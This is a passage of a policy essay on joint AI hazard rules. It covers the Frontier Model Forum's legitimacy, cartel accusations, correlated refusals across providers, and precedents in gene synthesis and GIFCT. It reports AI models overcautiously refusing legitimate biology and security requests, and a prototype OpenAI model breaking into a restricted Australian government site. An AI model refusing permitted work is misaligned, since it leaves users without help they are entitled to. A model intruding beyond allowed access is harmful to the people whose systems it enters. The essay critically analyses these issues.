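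The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, although hospitals and factories may take years to install the fix. Defences against biological threats take longer to develop. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

These estimates also measure general ability, and a model can be good at programming while knowing little about pathogens. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, although people can rent it. The lag may also change. According to remarks that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a leading model, could get only 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer used those remarks to argue for tighter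 export controls, but they also suggest that the lag could grow. Copying from American models would shorten it.

Once people can download an unrestricted model that does what a filter withholds, the filter still blocks honest users such as flu biologists, while capable attackers can use the download. Relaxing the filter fully would make the help easier to reach for less skilled attackers who could not run a large model themselves, so companies may do better to relax it partially or give biologists trusted access. The protection that wider participation provides is a weak justification for keeping every filter in place indefinitely.

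How much a new participant adds also depends on how far other developers trail the leaders. If the nearest unrestricted model is three months behind and the next is a year behind, persuading the nearest developer to restrict its model means that an unrestricted model catches up with the leaders' current models after twelve months instead of three. A company whose models are no better than the best freely downloadable one adds almost nothing to this delay, even if it joins in good faith.

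The weakest provider may also be a member of the Forum. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October. People need Meta's approval to download it, which gives Meta some control over who receives the model, but Meta cannot filter what they ask it after the download. The day after Meta's release, Reflection, an American start-up, released its model Beam under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it.

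### Agreement as evidence and as consent

The other argument for wide participation is that a widely accepted rule is more than one firm's view. This could mean that agreement is evidence that the rule is correct, or that the parties have consented to it.

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed how agreement can be evidence that a judgment is right. Suppose five companies independently judge whether a type of request is too dangerous to answer, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 84% of the time, and the figure rises as more companies take part.

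The calculation assumes that the companies judge independently, but the Forum's members read the same briefs and share a fear of blame that favours strict filters. If that fear makes them all lean towards refusing, the agreement of a seventh company with the same fear adds little evidence that a rule is right. A rule would gain more support from the agreement of a party that loses when refusals are too broad, such as a society of virologists or a developer whose business depends on open models.

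Anthropic is entitled to give up some of its own freedom to sell by agreeing to a rule. But neither it nor fifty other companies can agree to the rule on the biologist's behalf.

### Standards for judging private rule-makers

Political scientists have studied private rules for decades, often using forest certification as an example. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for logging, auditors check the forests, and shops favour wood with the FSC label. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), Benjamin Cashore asked how such schemes gain authority when no state orders anyone to obey. He distinguished pragmatic legitimacy, where people support a scheme because it serves their interests, from moral legitimacy, where they think it is right, and cognitive legitimacy, where they have come to take it for granted.

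In *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), Steven Bernstein and Cashore added a three-stage account of how a scheme gains political legitimacy. The scheme begins with a few participants who expect to benefit, then tries to recruit widely. It has political legitimacy only when a community comes to accept it as an appropriate place to settle common rules, even when a particular rule goes against its members. Recruiting widely is difficult because lenient standards attract companies and drive away campaigners, while strict ones do the reverse.

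In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They wanted it to be less demanding than perfect justice but to do more than describe what people happen to accept. They argued that an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, not persistently violate basic human rights, and provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not. It should also follow its declared aims and procedures, release enough information for outsiders to judge it, and let them challenge how it is held accountable.

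The Forum might reply that these tests are meant for more powerful bodies, since it is a trade association and claims no right to rule anyone. That is fair for its research grants and its channel for sharing information about jailbreaks. It is less convincing for guidance that may shape what models answer, because that guidance can affect people who never dealt with the Forum.

### How the Forum measures up

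On Cashore's tests, the Forum has clear support from self-interest among its members, who receive warnings and help write the guidance. Other developers can read the papers but don't receive the warnings. Moral support is harder to judge, because most people probably approve of the aim of stopping biological attacks, but few have had a chance to consider who should pursue it. Nobody yet takes the Forum for granted, though California's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" could lead developers and courts to do so. Forest certification creates market pressure because shoppers can choose labelled wood. The Forum certifies no models, so customers cannot reward companies for following its advice or punish them for ignoring it.

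The Forum is at the start of Bernstein and Cashore's sequence. It has had the same six members since May 2024, and no community outside them treats it as the place to settle disputes.

Democratic states have not consented to the rules either. No legislature has asked the Forum to make rules. The closest thing to such a request is the White House's instruction to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, but it concerned SAFA and came from the executive of one country.

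The Forum easily meets the requirement on human rights. Whether it has benefits that alternatives lack depends on the activity. Competitors would probably tell a regulator less about their own weaknesses than they tell each other, so the case for the Forum's sharing channel is strong. The case for letting the Forum decide which biological questions are too dangerous is weaker, because governments could decide that, as they already do for some materials and organisms.

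Buchanan and Keohane's test of whether conduct matches declared procedure applies to the advisory board that the founders promised at the launch. They repeated the promise in October 2023, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, but the Forum later stopped mentioning the board. The Forum's list of announcements up to September 2026 contained no appointment to it, so on the public record the board does not exist. A young organisation may change its plans, but the Forum has not publicly explained this change, and the board was its only formal commitment to give outsiders a regular role.

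The Forum is more open to criticism than it used to be. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invited outside experts to email comments on the Forum's jailbreak severity scale. The Forum will review them "in consultation with our members" and add what it considers relevant. It did not promise to publish the comments or to explain why it rejected any. FINRA's procedure is more demanding because the SEC publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules and the public's comments on them.

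The Forum released the scale with endorsements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The release included no endorsement from Meta, which may not be significant, or from any security researcher or customer outside the membership. Outsiders can read the scale and object to it, but they cannot do the same with the guidance on dual-use requests, which affects them more directly.

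### More producers and more of the people affected

More companies can join in making a rule without giving the people it governs any more say. The November 2026 Paris Call drew a broad group of companies and governments. Its signatories promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems, but CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. So many parties with different interests could probably sign only because the text commits them to little.

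Including more AI developers in the Forum does not guarantee that they all support joint rules. Meta is a member, but ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

Of the people the rules govern, users have the least say. The Forum consults scientists for its biology papers, and their advice has some influence, but the Forum chooses whom to ask and its members decide what to publish. The names under discussion for SAFA do not suggest that this will change. Besides the candidates for chief executive and scientific adviser, the companies considered Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg for the chair, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The reported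 list contains former officials, investors and safety researchers, but no one who would speak for working biologists or network defenders.

Other countries bear some of the risk but have no say in the rules. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into a restricted section of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI told the Australian government only in September, by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced compulsory reporting of security breaches, independent evaluation of frontier models and a new regulator. Those measures would give Australians a public body to complain to about breaches, but they do not address which questions a model refuses to answer.

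The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) shows that a private body can give affected people real power. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries, so timber companies can't change a rule on their own. A similar body for AI hazard policies might give a third of the votes to developers, a third to professions that depend on the models and a third to public health and security bodies.

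In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the usual objection that laypeople cannot judge dangerous technical matters and should not see the details. Residents were worried about Harvard's plans for recombinant DNA research, so the city appointed a panel of residents who were not specialists in the field. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for months and recommended that the work go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones. Its members needed to understand the kinds of risk, but not how to make anything. A panel on hazard policies could likewise decide how much a user's profession should count without seeing any jailbreaks.

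### The precedent in DNA manufacturing

The closest precedent for the Forum's biological work is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of companies that make DNA to order. Five companies founded it in 2009, and it now has several dozen members. These companies faced a problem like that of the AI developers, because one that refused an order for genetic material from a dangerous virus could lose the sale to a competitor.

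Members follow a common screening protocol. They compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens, and a person reviews suspicious matches. They check who the customer is, refuse orders when they cannot resolve their concerns, keep records for years and report worrying requests to the authorities.

A rival code from outside the leading companies made the consortium's rules stricter. According to the legal scholar Stephen Maurer, who worked with companies on early codes, two large manufacturers first proposed a cheaper system in which software would compare orders with a fixed list and nobody would review the results. A group of mostly German companies had drafted a stricter code with human review. The cheaper proposal found little support, and the two manufacturers then helped to found the consortium on the stricter terms.

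The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The companies holding the remaining fifth may screen well, badly or not at all. The estimate also excludes benchtop machines that let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA itself. By the same reasoning as in the five-company table, a determined buyer needs to find only one careless supplier.

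Membership does not guarantee good screening either. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, some of them in the consortium, and 36 had shipped the orders. This suggests that the wider coverage provided less protection than the 80% figure implies. But better tools can help all suppliers at once. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues, reported that several screening programs had missed toxins redesigned with AI. Before publishing, they worked privately with the programs' makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

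The consortium has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the Forum, for two reasons that have little to do with its size. Its database draws largely on governments' lists of dangerous organisms, so public authorities made the most contested decision. Refusal is also usually not final, because a customer with a real need can show her credentials and permits. The flu biologist could easily order genes from a seasonal strain, and with the right approvals she could obtain material from a controlled one. A chatbot that declines to summarise published papers applies no public list and usually doesn't ask for credentials. No government has written a list of forbidden questions, which would be much harder to write than a list of organisms.

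### Cohere's charge of a cartel

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development and a waiver from antitrust law, Aidan Gomez accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications firms and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called the plan "a cartel by any other name". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected that a few dominant companies would write them for the whole world and control how fast the technology advances.

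Gomez took two precedents from other industries. In 1975 the SEC gave three credit rating agencies a special status in its capital rules without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The companies whose bonds they graded paid them. The same three agencies still dominated 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. His other example was a 1985 exemption from European competition law. Carmakers had argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, and they won control over who could sell and service them.

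As far as the public record shows, the labs have not answered Gomez by name. Two days after his comments, Sam Altman defended coordination in general. According to The Standard's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, he said it was good for the industry to come together and make sure it had enough time to develop AI safely, and that people become frightened when they suspect some companies will not do the right thing. He spoke about what coordination could achieve but did not address Gomez's questions about who takes part and whose interests the rules protect.

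Cohere has its own interests here. In June Gomez warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*), and Cohere sells an alternative to American providers. It also signed a July letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models; Anthropic did not (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Costly common rules for frontier models would be bad for Cohere's position.

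The charge also comes from people who are not competitors. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, spoke of a "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Critics have some reason for suspicion, because the companies' joint work against model copying also protects their revenue.

The word "cartel" overstates what has happened so far. The companies have announced no agreement on what to sell or to whom, and their models' refusals in biology differ too widely to suggest a secret agreement. The word would fit a coordinated slowdown much better, since that would directly limit what competitors produce.

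### What admitting more companies would change

Cohere might meet some of the Forum's conditions. It joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 and has published a frontier framework (Cohere, 2025). In 2023, Gomez also discussed with Axios (2023) why companies that sell to businesses need different rules from those with consumer products. It is less clear that Cohere's models would pass the Forum's capability test, and there is no public sign that the company has applied.

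Admitting Cohere would answer part of Gomez's complaint. Cohere would see the drafts and the warnings, and as a developer with different customers and a stake in open models, it would bring some of the independent judgement that the current six lack. But the forum would still be an association of sellers. If the seven then agreed to refuse the same questions, their agreement would cover more of the market and look more like a cartel.

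More members could also weaken the rule, depending on how the Forum sets it. The Forum counts a safeguard as consensus only if every member's framework includes it, so a new member can remove a safeguard from the list but cannot add one. The current members' frameworks share eight of METR's nine elements. If all six non-members in METR's comparison joined, the common list would fall to seven at most, because five of them do not promise tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

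Evidence from Gomez's own example supports this. The SEC recognised four more rating agencies, but mergers had absorbed them all by 2000. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the smallest of the three survivors, won business, its two larger rivals gave more generous ratings that predicted defaults less well. Issuers chose and paid their raters, so each rater had a reason to please them. A 2006 law required the SEC to register agencies by published criteria, but the three largest still account for more than 90% of ratings. If SAFA certified many auditors and let laboratories choose among them, it could open the market but also lower the standard of audits.

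The DNA manufacturers avoided some of this by setting the protocol first and then admitting companies that agreed to follow it. That approach separates writing a rule from adopting it. Each additional company that adopts the rule improves protection if its models are capable enough to matter, and the group does not have to weaken the rule to suit it. People with no products to sell can also help write the rule.

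The car exemption suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on membership. In 2002 the European Commission required carmakers to give independent garages the technical information, tools and training they needed to compete, without making them join the carmakers' association. The Forum could similarly give any developer with adequate security the jailbreak reports that affect its models, and publish the principles in its dual-use guidance. This would help Cohere and smaller companies that could never pass the capability test. Li reported a related fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models unable to help write its standards.

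Gomez has not asked for a seat. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he told an investment summit in Toronto that the solutions would come from the public and governments, with industry in a consulting role. He also wanted countries to coordinate globally, and he praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation. These positions are hard to combine, because Trump had also rejected new government guardrails, and without American participation a global rule would not cover the companies whose models matter most.

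## Whether uniform rules leave users without an alternative

Cohere could gain some say in the Forum's rules by joining, but most users can only choose which company to use. A biologist who dislikes one company's filters can take her question to another. That choice helps less as more companies apply the same rule. Opponents of joint rules therefore object that coordination removes the main reason to tolerate private rules, which is that users can go elsewhere.

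### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and press for change (voice). Exit is quick and needs no help from others, but it shows managers only that something is wrong. Voice takes more effort but also gives them the reasons.

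Switching suppliers gets the biologist her answer from somebody else. It also takes business from her old supplier, which gives that supplier a reason to loosen a filter that blocks too much. The argument some people would add, that she consents to a supplier's rules by staying, is weak unless she can easily leave. David Hume made the same point about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). If people consent to a government by not emigrating, he wrote, then a man who wakes up on a ship at sea consents to the captain's authority by not jumping overboard.

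Limiting exit can also strengthen voice. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining public school to private schools, and the public school loses the people best able to explain what went wrong. He thought a tight monopoly could sometimes be better in such cases, because dissatisfied people would have to stay and complain. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* defends this argument against later writers who conclude that people have power only when they can leave easily. Schoppa argues that limited exit can push people into acting together. On this view, a common hazard policy would give virologists a single rule to oppose, whereas today each quietly works around a different one.

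But people who can't leave also need to know who made the rule and where to send a complaint. The biologist can't tell how many colleagues got the same refusal, or whether it came from her supplier's judgement or from joint guidance. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's argument, treats being unable either to leave or to complain as a sign of oppression. That is too strong for a chatbot that won't summarise papers she can read in a library, but it fits better when a small hospital needs help with an attack on its network and has no specialist to call.

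Hirschman's work also suggests a risk in trusted access. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he observed that the managers of a lazy monopoly may gain by letting their most awkward critics leave. A company that gives professors at large institutes a less restricted model will hear fewer complaints from professors. Students and small laboratories will still face the strict filter and will have fewer influential people on their side. Trusted access is still worth having because it gets answers to people who need them, but companies should keep counting wrongful refusals among users who do not qualify for it.

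### When every provider refuses the same request

If one provider wrongly refuses a biologist's request, the biologist can try another, but this helps less when providers make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three providers each wrongly refuse 20% of legitimate but borderline requests, and that users try all three. If the mistakes are independent, all three refuse 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of these requests. If the mistakes are identical, all three refuse the same 20%. Each provider's error rate is 20% in both cases, so measuring that rate for one model at a time would not reveal the difference.

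| Providers' mistakes | Legitimate requests that all three refuse | Overlap compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 1 |
| Half from a shared cause | 10.1% | 12.7 |
| Identical | 20% | 25 |

In the middle row, half of each provider's mistakes come from something all three share, such as the same list of suspicious words. Nearly all of the 10.1% comes from that shared half. Even a partly shared rule therefore removes most of the protection that users get from having three providers.

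Researchers call this pattern outcome homogenization, meaning that every available system turns away the same person or request. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the measure in the last column, which divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. The ratio is good for detecting a common cause, but it can be low even when every system fails many people. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models refused every request for a demonstration of a software flaw. Independent refusals at those rates would also overlap completely, so the ratio is 1, although nobody can get a demonstration from either model.

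Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared parts fail the same people. They trained simple models on German credit records and US census surveys to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on exactly the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different records from the same source, though average error rates were nearly identical. The overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for unfairness to groups could have missed it.

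Sharing a large pre-trained model, rather than data, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch overlapped most, contrary to the team's prediction. In the text tests, models overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small addition to it, as the team had expected.

All of these were small prediction tasks, and none involved a chatbot refusing a request. Still, they suggest a precaution for the Forum's unpublished test sets on dual-use requests. The members' filters are more likely to make different mistakes if each member builds its own filter and uses the test sets only to check it, instead of training it on the shared examples.

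Relying on the same judgement can also hurt the organisations that do so. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them somewhat more accurately. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm but hire worse people overall than if both had ranked the candidates themselves.

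The result comes from the second firm's choice. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, so any mistake in the list can affect its choice too. If it ranks the candidates itself, it has an independent ranking. The loss disappears when the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the top two names on the list are then the right ones.

A chatbot's answer isn't scarce in the way a job is, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to refusals, but an independent second opinion is still valuable. Later work on hiring is more reassuring about overall welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much welfare a market can lose when firms follow common advice, and finds no grave risk in the markets it models. But total welfare can be high while a few applicants, rejected by every firm, get nothing.

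Sometimes, however, everyone is right to reject a person. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without passing the bar exam. When every provider refuses a request, therefore, that is a problem only if the refusals are mistakes.

### The shared database of terrorist content

Internet platforms already run a joint system for finding dangerous material. In late 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database. Earlier in 2016 executives had resisted the idea because they feared it would also catch legitimate speech. They agreed to it under pressure from European legislators, who had threatened new laws after attacks in Paris and Brussels, as Douek (2020) recounts in *The Rise of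 Content Cartels*.

When a member finds terrorist material, it adds a hash to the database rather than the file itself. A hash is a number that identifies a file but cannot be used to rebuild it. Other members compute hashes of their users' uploads and look for matches. Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so nothing is removed automatically. By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Not all of GIFCT's 39 members used the database.

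The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements of this kind "content cartels" when platforms jointly remove material or people without adequate oversight. She identified four costs:

- A user cannot easily find out who made a decision or challenge it, and one platform's mistake can spread to the others.
- Cooperation makes decisions look more legitimate than they may be.
- The largest companies' definitions become the standard for small ones, which rarely have the staff to check each match.
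- When every platform removes the same thing, the public may suppose that each reached that view separately.

Errors can spread even when almost everyone agrees on the definition. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that lists child abuse images, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, which also stopped most British users from editing any page on the site. Douek expected more such mistakes with terrorist content, because a journalist or an activist may share the same video as a recruiter.

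The case for the database is also strong, and Douek sets out much of it. Extremists move to other platforms when one removes them. After Telegram closed accounts belonging to the Islamic State group, the group moved to Riot and then to TamTam, a smaller service. Small companies also cannot afford their own tools. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one young man in Poland ran alone, became popular with the group's propagandists, and he couldn't read Arabic well enough to moderate their posts. Joining GIFCT probably protected speech in his case, because it let him look for known propaganda when he might otherwise have had to remove everything in Arabic.

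GIFCT has changed considerably since Douek wrote. It began operating as an independent organisation in 2020 and had its effect on human rights assessed the next year. It also published outside experts' papers on broadening the database's criteria (GIFCT, 2021). By 2022 its own staff had taken over management of the database from the member companies (GIFCT, *Transparency Report 2022*, 2022). GIFCT publishes the criteria in its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022). A later working group recommended ways to make the database more open and accurate, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025 (GIFCT, *Hash-Sharing Database Review*). Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold the founders' seats on the board, but the members elected Discord and Twitch to two other seats for 2026.

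Two weaknesses remain. GIFCT members had left feedback on only about 2% of the hashes by the end of 2025. Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the original entry, which is encouraging, but the rest of the hashes had no recorded second opinion. Every way of removing an entry that GIFCT describes also depends on a member company. A journalist whose footage matched a wrong entry could appeal to each platform in turn, but winning one appeal would not necessarily correct the entry for the others. Douek proposed that joint removal systems offer a joint remedy, so that a successful challenge on one platform applies on all of them.

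GIFCT's criteria have also widened. At first they covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added videos that attackers had filmed of their own violence, and it later added manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2025 about 92% of hashes carried a label for a type of behaviour, and about three quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, a category Douek had singled out as notoriously vague.

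A single error in a joint hazard policy could do more damage than a wrong hash, because a wrong hash affects only copies of one file, while a wrong instruction to a classifier affects every question that resembles the one its designers had in mind.

### The case for leaving no alternative

When an AI capability could help someone kill thousands of people, a uniform rule is meant to prevent users from finding another willing supplier. Switching suppliers protects people when a bad product mainly hurts its buyer, but it can't protect the victims of an engineered virus, who aren't the customers. An attacker could also use any provider that a legitimate biologist turns to after being refused elsewhere.

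In the three-provider example, if each filter again misses one dangerous request in twenty, an attacker who tries all three providers gets an answer 14.3% of the time when the misses are independent and 5% of the time when they are identical. Switching from independent to identical filters therefore blocks about 93 more of every 1,000 dangerous requests, but it also means that all three providers refuse 192 more of every 1,000 legitimate borderline requests.

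The two groups differ in size, however. If there were 10,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one, identical filters would leave about 21,000 legitimate requests without an answer for every dangerous request they stopped. That could still be justified. If one dangerous answer in a thousand led to an attack that killed 10,000 people, each dangerous answer would cause ten deaths on average, while most of the 21,000 legitimate users would lose only time. The filters would be much harder to justify if a dangerous answer only saved a competent criminal an afternoon's work.

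Different rules also give companies a reason to compete by being lenient, just as they are tempted to free-ride on each other's safeguards. But competition for customers also corrects filters that are too strict, and it cannot easily do that without encouraging leniency. Public pressure can push companies toward stricter rules. When Facebook drew criticism in 2019 for keeping up a doctored video of the politician Nancy Pelosi, YouTube took the video down and won praise. In Douek's account, several platforms removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones soon after Apple did. Because companies can copy one another, forbidding them to coordinate would not guarantee users a choice.

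A common rule is also more predictable. A research institute could learn one set of conditions and prepare its documents once, and a scientific society could put its objections to one body. Companies that decide separately may treat the same experiment in six ways and change their decisions without notice. But a common rule is predictable only if it is published, because users can't plan around a rule they haven't seen. A secret one would deprive them of alternatives without letting them know what conditions they had to meet.

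These arguments justify leaving users without an alternative when a refusal is right and the harm would be enormous, but not on the many questions where reasonable companies disagree. When companies decide those questions separately, they can also learn from each other. If one company answers questions about flu strains for a year and nothing goes wrong, the others learn that their filters were probably too strict. Nobody should run that experiment with nerve agents, because a failure could not be undone.

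### A common core and separate decisions elsewhere

The natural compromise is to have uniform rules for a small core of catastrophic cases and leave the grey zone to each company. Douek drew a similar line for online speech. She thought platforms should cooperate where material is illegal, fairly easy to define and hard to detect without shared tools, and that each should decide alone and openly where it is legal and contested. For cases in between, she wanted evidence on factors such as the risk of harm, the accuracy of the technology and how contested the category is.

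For AI, a request would belong in the core if a successful attack could kill very large numbers of people, few honest users need the answer, and experts from different companies would sort the request the same way. A request for instructions to produce a nerve agent meets all three conditions. The biologist's question about published flu research does not, because more than a few honest users need the answer and experts would probably disagree about how to sort it. A request to demonstrate that a software flaw is real usually falls outside the core too, because an attack using the flaw would not kill very large numbers of people. Leaving decisions about such demonstrations to each company would also reduce the legal risk.

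Some requests covered by the core rules will still come from honest people. For example, a laboratory that makes antidotes may need to design proteins that resemble a toxin. The alternative to refusing such users has to be an identity check, because letting them turn to another supplier would defeat the purpose of the core rules.

The companies could also enforce the rules differently in the two areas. They should share jailbreaks and the examples their filters miss in the core, where missing an attacker does the most harm, even if sharing makes their mistakes more alike. They should build and tune their filters separately in the grey zone, where wrongful refusals do more harm than missed attackers.

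The main weakness of this plan is that the core may grow. GIFCT moved from one sanctions list to broad labels in a few years, with good reasons at each step. A company under pressure after an attack would have the same reasons to move a subject from the grey zone to the core, and its competitors would have little reason to object if the change spared them criticism. Filters are also imprecise, so if companies set them cautiously, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, even a narrow rule about pathogens can block many ordinary biology questions. The companies would therefore have to measure the boundary by what their models refuse as well as by what the rule forbids.

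### What would keep a common rule limited

Five practices would make the compromise much more defensible. The table compares what GIFCT does with what the Forum and its members are publicly known to do.

| Practice | GIFCT | The Forum and its members |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Public since 2022 | Thresholds and frameworks public; guidance on dual-use requests private |
| Reasons for refusal | Labels for members, not users | Varies; Fable 5 tells users when a filter intervenes |
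| Appeal | Each member must offer one; no joint appeal described | No joint route |
| Recognition of vetted users across firms | None described | Separate schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Expiry dates | None; members may remove entries | None announced |

Published criteria would let outsiders see when the core grows. GIFCT published its criteria without publishing any of the material they describe, and the companies could publish their principles while keeping jailbreaks and test questions secret.

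A company can explain a refusal without telling an attacker how to rephrase his request. It could name the broad category and state whether the rule is its own or shared with other companies. Knowing whose rule it is would solve part of the problem Douek described, because users would know whether it was worth trying another supplier and whom to blame. A company could not give this explanation while using a filter that secretly gives bad answers, which the Forum has listed as an experimental safeguard.

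Offering appeals is easy, but paying people to review them is expensive. At least five of the Forum's members already belong to GIFCT, directly or through a subsidiary, including Anthropic, which joined GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT requires its members to hear appeals against moderation decisions, so the companies can accept appeals as a condition of a joint scheme, although appealing a closed account differs from appealing a model's refusal to answer. Nobody could review every refusal by hand, but the companies could group similar complaints, have specialists review a sample, and correct the shared test set for every member when the specialists find a mistake.

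If AI companies accepted each other's identity checks, a researcher would have to prove who she is only once. Universities do something similar with eduroam, which lets visitors use a wireless network with the account from their home institution. An AI version could let an institute vouch for its staff to any participating company, and each company would still decide what to unlock. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to accept the other's checks today. One bad decision could open several models at once, so any company that discovered misuse would need to warn the rest quickly. A shared list of people every company must reject would carry more legal risk and be much harsher on anyone listed by mistake.

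Expiry dates would make the companies justify a rule again after circumstances change, for instance once a freely downloadable model gives the help that the rule forbids. Joint guidance on the grey zone could lapse after a year unless the members published new evidence, including their rate of wrongful refusals. A compulsory review would be safer than automatic expiry for the core rules, which might otherwise lapse during an unrelated dispute, as the 2015 cybersecurity act did.

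### The alternatives that remain

For now, the biologist has many alternatives, since models from Google, Amazon, Meta and Mistral answered most of the protein-design requests in the tests described earlier. Security workers have fewer choices among the leading models and may have to use downloadable Chinese models instead, as Hugging Face did.

Some Forum members also want such alternatives to exist. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the July letter in favour of open-weight models, and Cohere released its most powerful model, Command A+, for anyone to download, as Nichols reported. A company that supports open models can't consistently expect its own filters to be the final limit on what people can learn, although it may have signed the letter mainly for commercial reasons.

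Users can also lose access to a model for reasons other than hazard policy, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. Days later, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, urged governments to use models, such as Cohere's, that they can run on their own equipment and keep running if the supplier withdraws. Running a model themselves also protects customers from later changes to the supplier's filters.

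These alternatives are not equally available. A small laboratory may be unable to run a large model itself, and a government laboratory or a defence contractor may forbid its staff to use Chinese models. Such users depend on the six members and a few other Western suppliers, such as xAI, Mistral and Cohere. If all these suppliers adopted the same rule, these users would have no commercial alternative, while an attacker with the right equipment could still download and run a Chinese model.
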